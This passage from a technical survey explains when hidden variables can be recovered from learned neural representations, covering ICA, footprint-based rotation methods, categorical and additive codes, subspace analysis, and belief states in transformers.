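Real encoders meet the Gaussian target only approximately. Klindt and colleagues measured how far the representations of a LeJEPA network trained on ImageNet were from an isotropic Gaussian. The distance was 0.0049 in the output layer, where SIGReg applies, which is more than 100 times the value for a true Gaussian sample of the same size. It was 0.25 in the main body of the network, below that layer. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) also finds that trained representations are not isotropic Gaussian, and that SIGReg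 can be small even for distributions quite different from an isotropic Gaussian. The paper argues that the two terms of the loss conflict, because a vector's length is independent of its direction in an isotropic Gaussian, whereas good alignment requires length to depend on direction.

SIGReg can miss non-Gaussian structure because it tests random directions. Suppose a representation consists of 768 independent, fair binary variables. A random direction mixes all of them with small weights, and its excess kurtosis is typically about −0.008. In a batch of 256 examples, sampling error alone changes the measured kurtosis by about 0.3, so the deviation is practically undetectable. FastICA searches for the most non-Gaussian directions, and with enough data it could find the original axes, where the excess kurtosis is −2. A representation can therefore nearly satisfy SIGReg and still contain the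 structure that ICA needs.

Non-Gaussian directions can also be by-products of training. *DSReg* reports that, in encoders trained on images, FastICA left the hidden variables nearly as mixed as before. Those variables were Gaussian, so any non-Gaussian directions it found could not have been the variables.

Methods that constrain only the covariance can preserve the non-Gaussianity that ICA needs. Suppose the hidden variables are non-Gaussian, have the same distribution and change in the same way. Klindt and colleagues expect the best representation to be a rotation of φ(s₁), …, φ(s_n), where φ is the slowest function described above, but leave a rigorous treatment to future work. These functions are independent, and when the noise has constant strength, φ(s) is Gaussian only if s is. By Comon's theorem, ICA would then recover every hidden variable up to order, sign and a monotonic distortion.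 For the variable between two walls, φ(s) has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, which makes it easy to separate. A covariance constraint can therefore be a better first step for ICA than SIGReg, even if SIGReg gives better linear recovery.

### Separating variables by their speed

Time can reveal a rotation that the distribution hides. Suppose two Gaussian variables have different correlations between views, ρ₁ = 0.95 and ρ₂ = 0.92, and the representation is h = Qs. The covariance matrix between the representations of the two views is

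E[h′hᵀ] = Q diag(ρ₁, ρ₂) Qᵀ,

where diag(ρ₁, ρ₂) has the two correlations on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of Q. A user can estimate the matrix from pairs of representations and recover both variables up to order and sign, with no need for non-Gaussian distributions. If Q rotates by 45 degrees, each output has a covariance of 0.015 with the other output in the next view. This covariance is zero only when the outputs are the hidden variables themselves.

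This method cannot work under the first theorem's assumption that every variable has the same ρ, because the matrix is then ρ times the identity and every direction is an eigenvector. But unequal speeds can spoil the first step, because the encoder may store the square of a slow variable instead of a fast variable. If the slow variable has correlation 0.99 and the fast one 0.90, the square of the slow variable has correlation 0.98. An encoder with two outputs then stores the slow variable and its square, and drops the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in their simulations.

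The encoder keeps every variable if the smallest correlation is larger than the square of the largest, that is, if the fastest variable loses correlation less than twice as fast as the slowest. The paper calls equal speeds necessary for training all outputs together, but its own inequality allows some unequal speeds. Correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 satisfy it, because 0.95² is 0.9025. Training then gives a linear mixture that the temporal method can separate.

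Sprekeler and colleagues' 2014 method avoids this limit by extracting one variable at a time. It finds the slowest variable, removes all functions of it from the data, and repeats. It allows non-Gaussian variables if their speeds differ. But errors accumulate from one variable to the next, and Klindt and colleagues put its practical limit at about six variables.

Pairs of images that share some hidden variables offer a different signal. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds pairs in which, for instance, the object stays still while the lighting changes, and requires one block of outputs to agree across each pair. If the changes cover every direction of the varying variables, that block can't depend on them. This separates the shared variables from the varying ones, but the variables within each group stay mixed. In the table scene, each group contains one variable, so the method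 would recover both position and brightness.

### Separating variables by what they affect

Rotating a Gaussian representation doesn't change its distribution, but it does change which pixels depend on each output. *DSReg* uses this to find the rotation. It defines a hidden variable's footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that it ever affects. These are the rows where the variable's column is not always zero in the Jacobian D, the matrix of derivatives of each observed variable with respect to each hidden variable. If the representation is h = Qs, where s is the vector of hidden variables and Q is a rotation, then a further rotation R gives outputs Rh, and the derivatives with respect to these outputs are DQᵀRᵀ. *DSReg* chooses the R for which the fewest entries of this matrix are ever nonzero.

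The paper gives an example with two observed variables:

x₁ = s₁ + sin s₂ and x₂ = s₂ + sin s₂.

The rows of the Jacobian are (1, cos s₂) and (0, 1 + cos s₂), so three entries are active. After a rotation by an angle t, the rows become

(cos t + sin t cos s₂, −sin t + cos t cos s₂) and (sin t (1 + cos s₂), cos t (1 + cos s₂)).

Unless t is a multiple of 90 degrees, all four entries are active. Counting them identifies the hidden variables even though both are Gaussian.

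The paper's main theorem is that every rotation with the fewest active entries recovers the individual variables, up to order and sign, under two assumptions. The first, structural diversity, is that no two variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as when a lamp affects every pixel and an object only some of them. The second, functional no-cancellation, is that for each observed variable, no weighted sum of its active derivatives is zero everywhere, where the weights are fixed and not all zero.

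If x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, the no-cancellation assumption fails because both derivatives of x₁ equal 1. Rotating the Jacobian by 45 degrees changes these derivatives to √2 and 0 but leaves three active entries, as before, so the method can't distinguish the original from the rotation. In simulations that blended linear and nonlinear observation functions, a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough for good recovery.

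The proof of the theorem compares any rotation with the hidden variables themselves. An output that mixes several variables has the union of their footprints, because the derivatives can't cancel. Since a rotation is invertible, we can assign each output a different hidden variable that it contains. Replacing every output with its assigned variable never adds active entries, so no rotation has fewer active entries than the hidden variables do. In a tie, every mixed output would have the same footprint as its assigned variable. In the mixed output whose assigned variable has the smallest footprint, any other variable's footprint would have to fit inside that one and be at least as large. The two footprints would then be identical, which structural diversity rules out.

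In practice, the method estimates the Jacobian around selected data points by regressing the observations on nearby representations. It then minimises the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is easier to optimise than the number of nonzero derivatives. The paper scores the result by matching each output to one hidden variable and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1. All the tests below used Gaussian hidden variables.

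| Test | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact random rotation of simulated variables | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Images with independently coloured parts | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Images with moving objects | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 3DShapes, rendered objects in a room | 0.64 | 0.92 |

In the first test, FastICA scored 0.64, no better than leaving the representation unchanged. The new method fell short of 1 partly because minimising the sum of absolute values sometimes selects a slightly mixed rotation. On 3DShapes, linear decoding was necessarily as accurate after the rotation as before. In a separate scaling study, the score fell slowly from 0.85 with 128 variables to 0.82 with 2,048.

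Two hidden variables can easily have identical footprints in images. If an object can move anywhere in the frame, for example, its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels. *DSReg* calls structural diversity a mild requirement and suggests that the real world might not produce identical footprints, but its test with moving objects avoided the problem by giving each object its own lane. On dSprites, where a single shape moves in both directions, the method scored only 0.60. The paper attributes the low score to the first step, since only about 53% of the variance in the hidden variables was linearly decodable, but overlapping footprints may also have contributed.

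ICA needs only the representations, so it can run on a language model, where the observations are discrete tokens and have no derivatives. ICA also works when all the variables have the same footprint or the observations are linear in them. DSReg needs the original observations, a differentiable observation function, and more neighbouring examples around each selected point than the representation has coordinates, but it works even if all the hidden variables are Gaussian. The variables don't have to be independent either, because the argument about footprints doesn't rely on independence once the representation is a rotation of the hidden state.

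## Recovering categorical hidden variables

The hidden variables so far have been numbers, such as a position or a brightness. A categorical variable, such as whether the object on the table is a cup, a book or a plant, has no numerical value for a mixing matrix to multiply. A network can store it only by assigning a vector to each category. The choice of these vectors, called the code, largely determines whether linear ICA can recover the categories.

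### Codes for a single variable

The simplest way to represent a categorical variable as a vector is a one-hot code, which has one entry per category, set to 1 for the current category and 0 for the others. A lamp with two settings is (1, 0) when dim and (0, 1) when bright. Two points always lie on a line, so a two-valued variable needs only one dimension, whatever vectors the network uses for its values. Ordinary ICA can therefore treat it as a single number. A two-valued variable is never Gaussian, and it doesn't need a density because Forré proves identifiability with characteristic functions, which exist for every distribution.

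One contrast function can still fail. A variable that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p has excess kurtosis

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

The excess kurtosis of a binary variable is −2 when p is 0.5 and 95 when p is 0.01, but it passes through zero near p = 0.21. ICA therefore needs a contrast function other than kurtosis to separate two lamps that are each bright 21% of the time.

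With three categories, the one-hot vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each vector's entries add up to 1, so the three points lie in a plane. In general, the one-hot vectors for k categories lie in a space of k − 1 dimensions, and their coordinates depend on each other because a 1 in one entry means the rest are 0.

Whitening doesn't remove this dependence. If the three categories are equally likely, whitening turns the points into an equilateral triangle with corners at (1.41, 0), (−0.71, 1.22) and (−0.71, −1.22). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but when the first is 1.41, the second must be 0. No rotation of the triangle makes them independent, because two independent coordinates that each take at least two values have at least four combinations of values, and the triangle has only three corners. The usual goal of ICA, one output per hidden variable with all outputs independent,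 is therefore impossible here.

The shape after whitening depends only on the probabilities. Suppose the k category vectors are affinely independent, meaning that they span k − 1 dimensions and none is wasted. Let w_i be the whitened vector of category i, which has probability p_i. Whitening makes the average of w_i zero and the average of w_i w_iᵀ the identity, and these two facts fix all the lengths and angles:

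w_i · w_i = 1/p_i − 1, and w_i · w_j = −1 for different categories.

The squared distance between two corners is therefore 1/p_i + 1/p_j. A category with a probability of 1% lies about 10 units from the mean, regardless of its position in the network's original representation.

### Independent subspaces

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) looks for mutually independent blocks of coordinates. Coordinates within a block may depend on each other. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz) extends the example of voices at a party to groups of people talking about independent topics. Within a group, what one person says depends on what the others say. In the table scene, the object's category needs a block of two coordinates and the lamp's setting a block of one.

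The blocks must be irreducible, meaning that no linear map splits a block into smaller independent parts. Otherwise the grouping would be arbitrary. For example, three independent binary variables could be grouped as the first two and the third, or as the first and the last two. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* presents this requirement as the key condition and sketches a proof. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026) applies a later version of the uniqueness theorem, which Gutch and Theis published in 2012. In this version, any two decompositions into irreducible, non-Gaussian blocks with finite covariance have blocks of the same sizes, and each block in one decomposition is an invertible matrix times a block in the other. After whitening, that matrix is a rotation or reflection.

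If every block has size 1, only the order, sign and scale of the components are undetermined, as in Comon's theorem. In a larger block, the orientation of the axes is also undetermined. A categorical variable with affinely independent vectors meets all the conditions. It has finitely many values, so its variance is finite and it isn't Gaussian. A counting argument below shows that its block is irreducible.

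A common way to find the blocks is to run ordinary ICA and then group the outputs that depend on each other. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, credit Jean-François Cardoso with first observing that this often works. Szabó and colleagues had proved it for methods that minimise the sum of the outputs' entropies. Their separation theorem assumes that any weighted sum of a block's coordinates u_i, with squared weights that add up to 1, satisfies

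H(Σ w_i u_i) ≥ Σ w_i² H(u_i).

Under this condition, the coordinates of the true blocks are among the solutions with the lowest total entropy, so the only remaining step is to group the coordinates into blocks. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* states the theorem for blocks of different sizes, which categorical variables usually need. The condition holds for round distributions and for two-dimensional distributions that are unchanged by a 90-degree rotation.

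A categorical variable has no density, so this theorem can apply only after adding some noise, and even then a triangle violates the condition. In three directions, 60 degrees apart, two corners of the triangle project onto the same value, which gives a low entropy. Two perpendicular axes can include at most one of these directions, so another is a mixture of the axes, and its entropy is lower than the weighted average that the condition requires. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work. Póczos and colleagues report that several algorithms use the method successfully, although nobody had a proof for general blocks.

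For kurtosis, there is a simple argument that needs no densities. Let an output have weight r_m on a unit direction in block m, with squares that add up to 1, and let κ_m be the excess kurtosis in that direction. Because the blocks are independent, the output's excess kurtosis is

r₁⁴κ₁ + r₂⁴κ₂ + …

This is the earlier formula with blocks in place of single variables. By the same inequality, the output with the most extreme kurtosis lies entirely inside one block. The directions perpendicular to that output still form independent blocks, one of them now smaller, so the same argument applies to the next output. ICA by kurtosis therefore finds the blocks if every search reaches the most extreme direction and the remaining directions don't all have zero kurtosis.

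### The additive code

An additive code is a sum of one vector per hidden variable, chosen by that variable's category. For the lamp and the object,

h = b + u(lamp) + v(object),

where b is a constant offset. The softmax argument shows how training can produce such a code. If the true score of every label is one number for the lamp's setting plus another for the object's category, the log-odds are linear in the two one-hot codes placed side by side. A network that matches those log-odds then stores a linear function of the two codes, which is an additive code.

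Two lamp settings and three objects give six hidden states. Suppose the network computes these representations:

| | Cup | Book | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Bright | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 3) | (2, 3, 2) |

The three dim scenes form a triangle. Brightening the lamp adds (1, 1, 2) to each, giving an identical, parallel triangle. The six points are the corners of a slanted triangular prism.

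If all six states are equally likely, whitening straightens the prism. The lamp's coordinate becomes −1 or +1, at right angles to an equilateral triangle with sides of 2.45. The prism could still be turned in any direction, and ICA has to find the lamp's axis. The lamp has an excess kurtosis of −2. The triangle has −1.5 in every direction in its plane, because the fourth moment averages out over three corners 120 degrees apart. An output with squared weight a on the lamp therefore has excess kurtosis

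−2a² − 1.5(1 − a)².

An output's excess kurtosis is −2 when the output is the lamp alone, −1.5 when it lies in the plane of the triangle, and −0.875 halfway between. Absolute kurtosis therefore peaks at both kinds of unmixed output, so FastICA returns one output for the lamp and two for the object.

In the original coordinates, the lamp output is proportional to −2h₁ + h₂ + 4h₃, which is 0 for all three dim scenes and 7 for all three bright ones. One possible pair of coordinates for the object is (h₁ − h₂, 2h₁ − h₃). This pair is (0, 0) for a cup, (2, 3) for a book and (−1, 2) for a plant, whatever the lamp's setting.

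ICA would return a different pair of directions, because kurtosis is the same in every direction in the plane, so sampling error determines the angle. The images form three clusters at the corners of the triangle, and the clusters contain the same images at every angle, so a standard clustering algorithm applied to the two coordinates still recovers the category of each image.

The names of the clusters remain arbitrary. Two settings and three objects allow 2! × 3! = 12 namings, and two labelled images can be enough to choose among them. If one shows a dim cup and the other a bright book, the remaining object cluster must be the plant. Blocks with the same number of categories can also swap places. But a category, unlike a position, has no scale or sign to recover. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) similarly argues for discrete hidden variables. Particular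 values of a continuous variable have no stable meaning if any rescaling fits the data, and cutting the variable into categories afterwards gives thresholds that depend on the scale.

### Finding the blocks

The user may not know how many categories each variable has. In the prism, the dependence between outputs makes them easy to group. The lamp output has no mutual information with the two object outputs, which share 1.58 bits with each other for most angles because each alone usually determines the category.

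Póczos and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. They run ICA, estimate the mutual information between every pair of outputs, and cluster the outputs so that dependence is strong within clusters and weak between them. In a simulation, they mixed ten hidden blocks of two to five dimensions each, 30 dimensions in all, and recovered the blocks from 30,000 samples without specifying their sizes in advance. *Towards a General Independent Subspace Analysis* (Theis, 2006) also finds unknown block sizes, but does so by extending JADE, an ICA algorithm that builds several matrices from fourth-order statistics and searches for one rotation that makes them all nearly diagonal. In Theis's version, the rotation only has to make the matrices block-diagonal.

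Pairwise dependence can miss a block, as Póczos and colleagues warn. A variable with four equally likely categories is an example. Its whitened vectors are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which can be turned so that they are

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

Each coordinate is a fair binary variable with an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, so a search by kurtosis selects exactly these axes. The third coordinate is the product of the first two, so the three are pairwise independent but not jointly independent. An algorithm that checks only pairs would therefore treat the single four-valued variable as three separate binary ones. Testing groups of three outputs would catch this case, but the number of tests grows with the cube of the number of outputs.

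### The joint code

A joint code gives every combination of categories its own direction. The network in the example could have one coordinate for "dim with cup", another for "dim with book", and so on. The six vectors are affinely independent and span five dimensions, compared with three for the additive code. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables, and ten variables with three categories each need 20 dimensions in an additive code and 59,048 in a joint code.

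No linear map can split a joint code into independent parts. To see why, suppose k affinely independent points did split into two independent parts with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, where d₁ + d₂ = k − 1 and both are at least 1. A part that spans d₁ dimensions takes at least d₁ + 1 different values, and the other part takes at least d₂ + 1. Because the parts are independent, every value of one occurs with every value of the other. The number of points is therefore at least

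(d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) = d₁ + d₂ + 1 + d₁d₂ = k + d₁d₂,

which is more than k. For the six states, a split into one and four dimensions would need at least 10 points, and a split into two and three would need 12. The same count proves that the block of a single categorical variable is irreducible.

Linear ICA fails even when the lamp and the object are exactly independent and the code is exactly linear in the six joint states. A linear probe trained with labels succeeds on the same code. For example, the three coordinates for bright scenes sum to 1 when the lamp is bright and 0 when it is dim. In a joint code, any function of the hidden state can be written as a weighted sum of the coordinates, so accurate linear probes for every variable are not evidence that ICA can find those variables.

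If the six states are equally likely, whitening places them at the corners of a regular five-dimensional simplex, where all the corners are equivalent. Ten directions split the states three against three, and each has an excess kurtosis of −2. The lamp's direction is one of these ten, and it can't be distinguished from the other nine using the distribution of the representation alone.

Many codes lie between the two extremes. Zhang and colleagues distinguish models in which each hidden variable has a separate effect on an observation from models that also include effects of combinations. The same distinction applies to a representation of two binary variables with values −1 and +1:

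h = c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₁₂s₁s₂.

The code is additive when the interaction vector c₁₂ is zero, and joint when c₁, c₂ and c₁₂ are linearly independent. Whitening scales every direction to unit variance, so if the code is joint and both variables are fair, the whitened representation is a rotation of (s₁, s₂, s₁s₂), which is the tetrahedron again, however short c₁₂ was. When c₁₂ is short, dropping the direction with the smallest variance before whitening leaves approximately the additive part.

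### Factoring the probability table

Whitening a joint code leaves only the probabilities of the states, so a user can work with those probabilities directly. The user first clusters the representations, so that each cluster is one hidden state, and counts how often each state occurs. The user then arranges these frequencies in a table whose rows and columns are independent.

Suppose there are two binary variables, the lamp (dim or bright) and the object (cup or book), and the four clusters have probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. A 2 by 2 table is independent exactly when the products of its two diagonals are equal. Apart from swapping rows, columns or the two variables, there are three ways to arrange four cells, one for each choice of the cell diagonally opposite 0.42:

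| Cell opposite 0.42 | Product of that diagonal | Product of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.0504 | 0.0504 |
| 0.18 | 0.0756 | 0.0336 |
| 0.28 | 0.1176 | 0.0216 |

Only the first arrangement makes the two variables independent. One variable then has probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the other has 0.6 and 0.4. If these are the lamp and the object, the user has recovered both, up to names.

Linear ICA fails on this example. In the joint code, the two variables have excess kurtosis of −1.24 and −1.83. A third direction separates "dim with cup" and "bright with book" (probabilities 0.42 and 0.12) from the other two combinations. The resulting groups have nearly equal probabilities, 0.54 and 0.46, so this direction has an excess kurtosis of −1.97. A search for the most extreme kurtosis therefore selects this direction, which matches neither variable.

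If all four cells have probability 0.25, every diagonal product is 0.0625 and all three arrangements are independent. The hidden variables could be the lamp and the object, or either of them and a third variable that records which diagonal of the lamp-object table the scene is on. These three binary variables are the three coordinates of the tetrahedron. The four cells could also be a single variable with four categories. If only one variable is fair, two arrangements remain. With lamp probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a fair object, the table determines the lamp but not the object. The arrangement is unique only when neither variable is fair.

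Recovering nearly fair variables requires a lot of data. In a wrong arrangement, the logarithm of the ratio between the diagonal products is twice the log-odds of one of the variables. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this logarithm is 0.81, and it takes about 500 observations to make it four times its standard error. With 0.51 and 0.49, it is only 0.08, and reaching four standard errors takes about 40,000 observations.

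Larger tables have more wrong arrangements, but an arrangement must also meet more constraints for its row and column variables to be independent. Six states fit into a 2 by 3 table in 60 ways, ignoring the order of rows and columns. If the lamp has probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the objects 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only one of the 60 makes the variables independent. If all six states are equally likely, all 60 do.

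*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen et al., 2024) also recovers the joint state first and factors it afterwards, but doesn't assume that the variables are independent. The hidden state has a discrete part, such as the kind of object, and a continuous part, such as its size. For each discrete state, smoothly changing the continuous part moves the image along a connected surface. If the image determines the hidden state, the surfaces for different discrete states never meet, so the surface an image lies on identifies its discrete state.

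Kong and colleagues factor that state using what each variable affects, much as DSReg does. They require that every joint state occurs and that the parts of the observation affected by one variable are never a subset of those affected by another. Their other conditions exclude arbitrary merging and splitting of variables. The subset condition resolves the ambiguity for two fair variables, a and b, where a affects only the first pixel and b only the second. If we replace b with a variable c that records whether a and b agree, the second pixel depends on both a and c. The pixels affected by c are then a subset of those affected by a, so the condition rules out this description.

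The table scene violates the condition in a different way, because a lamp that lights the whole picture affects every pixel that the object affects. DSReg's weaker condition allows this.

### Which code trained networks use

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a reason to expect additive codes. They prove that a code must be additive if linear classifiers trained on some combinations of categories also work on all the others, and predict the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. The proof applies to two-valued variables and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. It also shows that the vector separating the two values of one variable must be perpendicular to the corresponding vector for every other variable. ICA doesn't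 need these vectors to be perpendicular, because whitening would make them so anyway.

When a representation encodes two binary variables jointly rather than separately, each of the four combinations has its own direction. If the training set contains only three of the combinations, no training example varies along the fourth direction. The classifier therefore learns nothing about that direction and can't predict reliably for the fourth combination.

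Real networks only approximate the ideal behaviour that the theorem describes. Uselis and colleagues measured how well sums of one vector per category reproduced the representations of CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained on captioned images, and DINO, which is trained on images alone. On three datasets, the sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Networks for which the sums explained more of the variance also classified unseen combinations more accurately.

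These percentages probably overstate how additive the whole representation is, because Uselis and colleagues computed them after projecting the representations onto the directions used by linear probes. In a joint code, a probe that outputs exactly 1 for its category and 0 for the others would make this projection perfectly additive, even though ICA on the full representation would fail. Real probes are less exact, but the percentages still mainly describe the part of the representation that the probes use. A user who had trained such probes would already know the categories and would not need ICA.

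### Conditions for recovery

Recovering categories with linear ICA depends on the following conditions.

- The code is additive, or its interactions are small enough to discard before whitening.
- The hidden variables are independent. If cups appear mostly under bright lamps, whitening no longer makes the lamp's direction perpendicular to the object's plane.
- Every category occurs in the data. A missing category adds no direction, so the method would treat an object with three categories as having two. A rare one can dominate the search. At a probability of 0.1%, the direction that separates it from the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 995.
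- The category vectors are affinely independent within each variable, and the blocks of different variables share no directions. If four categories lie at the corners of a parallelogram and their probabilities factor, ICA will split that one variable in two. Uselis and colleagues found that ordered or continuous properties usually occupy at most four dimensions, however many values they have. Such a block can still be irreducible, but the counting argument no longer guarantees it.
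- The noise is small compared with the distance between clusters. With lamp clusters at −1 and +1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, reading the sign gives the wrong setting about once in 30,000 images. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it does so once in 44. Images that leave the category uncertain can also fall between the corners, even without noise.
- The sizes of the blocks are known, or the dependence between outputs reveals them.

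### Binary observations and known alphabets

"Binary ICA" usually refers to a different problem, in which the observations are binary. In two-step recovery, the representation is a vector of real numbers, and only the hidden variables are categorical.

*Binary Independent Component Analysis with OR Mixtures* (Nguyen and Zheng, 2010) studies observed variables that are 1 whenever at least one of their causes is 1, as when any of several diseases produces the same symptom. It proves that if no two causes affect exactly the same observed variables, then each cause's probability and the variables it affects can be identified, up to the order of the causes. With m observed variables, there can be as many as 2ᵐ − 1 causes.

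In their small example, one cause has probability 0.2 and affects only x₁, while another has probability 0.5 and affects both x₁ and x₂. Both observations are 0 with probability 0.4, and x₁ alone is 1 with probability 0.1. The second cause must be absent in both cases, so the first has probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The observation x₂ is never 1 alone, which rules out a cause that affects only x₂. Both observations are 1 with the remaining probability of 0.5, which is the probability of the second cause. The method depends on the asymmetry of "or", in which a cause can switch an observation on but never off, and weighted sums of category vectors lack this asymmetry.

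In *Binary Independent Component Analysis*, Hyttinen, Barin-Pacela and Hyvärinen (2021) assume a linear mixture of continuous hidden variables but observe only a noisy binary value for each coordinate of the mixture, roughly whether it is above a threshold. Thresholding removes most of the information about the shape of the distributions, so non-Gaussianity is of little use. They instead rely on the hidden variables' means and variances changing between segments of the data.

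With only two observed variables, the mixing matrix is still not identifiable. Each segment provides two frequencies and one correlation. Swapping the rows of the matrix leaves the correlation unchanged, and adjusting the means of the hidden variables restores the frequencies. In experiments, the model appeared to become identifiable with more observed variables. Rounding a representation to zeros and ones before running ICA is therefore risky, because it discards the exact positions of the points, which contain the information that separates the variables.

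Research on finite alphabets is closer to the categorical problem. *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures* (Behr and Munk, 2015) assumes that the hidden variables take values from a known set of numbers, but that the weights and the value of each variable in each observation are unknown. Knowing this set can be enough to separate several variables from a single mixture, where ICA has no rotation to choose. For example, if two variables take the values 0 and 1 and their positive weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 1, the mixture is always 0, a₁, a₂ or 1. Both weights and both variables can be recovered if a₁ and a₂ differ and at least one observation has only one variable equal to 1. If the two variables are always equal, the mixture is only ever 0 or 1 and the weights can't be recovered.

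Behr and Munk's method doesn't require the variables to be independent, but it doesn't transfer directly to a trained network, because the positions of three or more categories are unknown and differ from network to network. When the clusters are tight, though, the geometry of an additive code can also reveal variables that aren't independent. In the prism, (1, 1, 2) is the only vector, apart from its sign, that joins the six points into three separate pairs. A user could find the lamp's direction from that fact alone, even if bright lamps and cups tended to occur together.

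## When the representation stores beliefs about categories

The codes in the previous section assume that the observation determines the category, but text rarely does. After the words "She reached for the lamp", the lamp may be on or off, so a predictor can at best assign a probability to each possibility. These probabilities form a belief, which the representation has to store instead of the category.

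Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain how beliefs change using a three-step process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a fair random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown step and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to it being the fixed 1, with the random bit next, and 1/3 to it being the random bit, with a 0 next. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so the observer now knows the step. If a 0 follows, it is equally likely to be the random bit or the fixed 0.

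A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. The point is at a corner when the state is certain, as in a one-hot code, and inside the triangle when the evidence is partial. The same researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the output of another three-state process. In theory, the possible beliefs about that process form a fractal pattern in the triangle. A linear regression from the network's 64 coordinates to the three probabilities reproduced the pattern closely. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

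### Mixtures of log-posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a different form, in which the network stores logarithms of probabilities. In their model of text, the hidden variables are discrete "concepts", such as topic, tense or sentiment. A configuration z gives a value to every concept, and the context x and the next token y are independent given z. The belief about z given the context is p(z | x), and its logarithm, log p(z | x), is called a log-posterior.

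By Bayes' rule, any configuration z that is compatible with x and y satisfies

log p(y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | z) − log p(z | x, y).

Averaging both sides over z with weights p(z | y) leaves the left side unchanged because it doesn't contain z. By the softmax argument, the differences between tokens are then linear in the representation. The average of log p(y | z) depends only on the token, so it becomes a constant offset. If the last term is negligible, the representation is a linear mixture of log-posteriors. The last term is zero when the context and the next token together determine every concept.

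This mixture has one entry per configuration, like a joint code, so ten binary concepts give 1,024 entries. The belief about a single concept is a sum over many configurations. Because the logarithm of a sum is not a weighted sum of logarithms, no linear unmixing can extract one concept from the mixture.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, aim for a mixture with separate entries for each concept:

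h(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b,

where each log p(z_i | x) lists the log-posteriors of all the values of concept i. Their theorem has three conditions.

- **Token diversity.** There are enough tokens whose label vectors differ in linearly independent ways, as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem.
- **Nearly certain concepts.** The context almost determines every concept. The joint belief is then close to the product of the separate beliefs, so its logarithm is close to a sum.
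- **Limited variation across tokens.** The distribution p(z | y) changes very little from one token to another, and the change has to shrink as the concepts become more certain.

The proof also shows that in the equation comparing token y with a reference token y₀, the weight on value v of concept i is p(z_i = v | y) − p(z_i = v | y₀). For each concept, these weights sum to zero over its values. A binary concept therefore enters the equation only through its log-odds, and a concept with k values takes up at most k − 1 dimensions, as in the additive code.

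### When the approximation is accurate

A case with one concept and two tokens shows how much the omitted term can matter. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the next word is "bright" with probability 0.6 if it is on and 0.4 if it is off. The only other possible next word is "dark". Under the mixture formula, the log-odds of "bright" are 0.2 times the log-odds that the lamp is on.

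| Belief that the lamp is on | Log-odds of "bright" by the formula | True log-odds of "bright" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 99.99% | 1.84 | 0.41 |

The formula works for a vague belief but fails for a nearly certain one, which is the case the theorem addresses. The condition of limited variation doesn't fix this, because it makes the omitted term small by making all the differences between tokens small. The lemma in the proof applies equally to the term the theorem keeps, so both terms can shrink to zero together, and the theorem doesn't establish that the omitted one shrinks faster.

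The formula is accurate for confident beliefs when the next token nearly identifies the concept. If "bright" has probability 0.999 with the lamp on and 0.001 with it off, then for a 99% belief that the lamp is on, the formula gives 4.59 and the true value is 4.50. The language of a text is a realistic example, because the next word of a French text is usually French. When tokens carry little information about the concept, their log-odds are almost linear in the concept's probability, which is the quantity the regression on the three-state process recovered.

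The empirical checks of the conditions are indirect. For 27 concepts, the 2026 paper trained linear probes to distinguish words such as "accept" and "accepted", and measured how uncertain the probes remained. In Pythia language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits, which corresponds to about 98% confidence. But each of these words makes the concept explicit, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that a text leaves open. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used another method and estimated the remaining uncertainty at 0.75, although their theory requires a value near zero. Their estimated bound on the omitted term was below 0.09, but the bound depends on the logarithm of the uncertainty and would be about 24 times larger at an uncertainty of 0.001.

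They also compared each probe with the vector that separates the two values of its concept. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each probe aligned much better with its own concept's vector than with those of other concepts, including on held-out words. This supports the view that the models store concepts linearly, but it doesn't show whether they store log-odds or probabilities.

### Unmixing with sparsity

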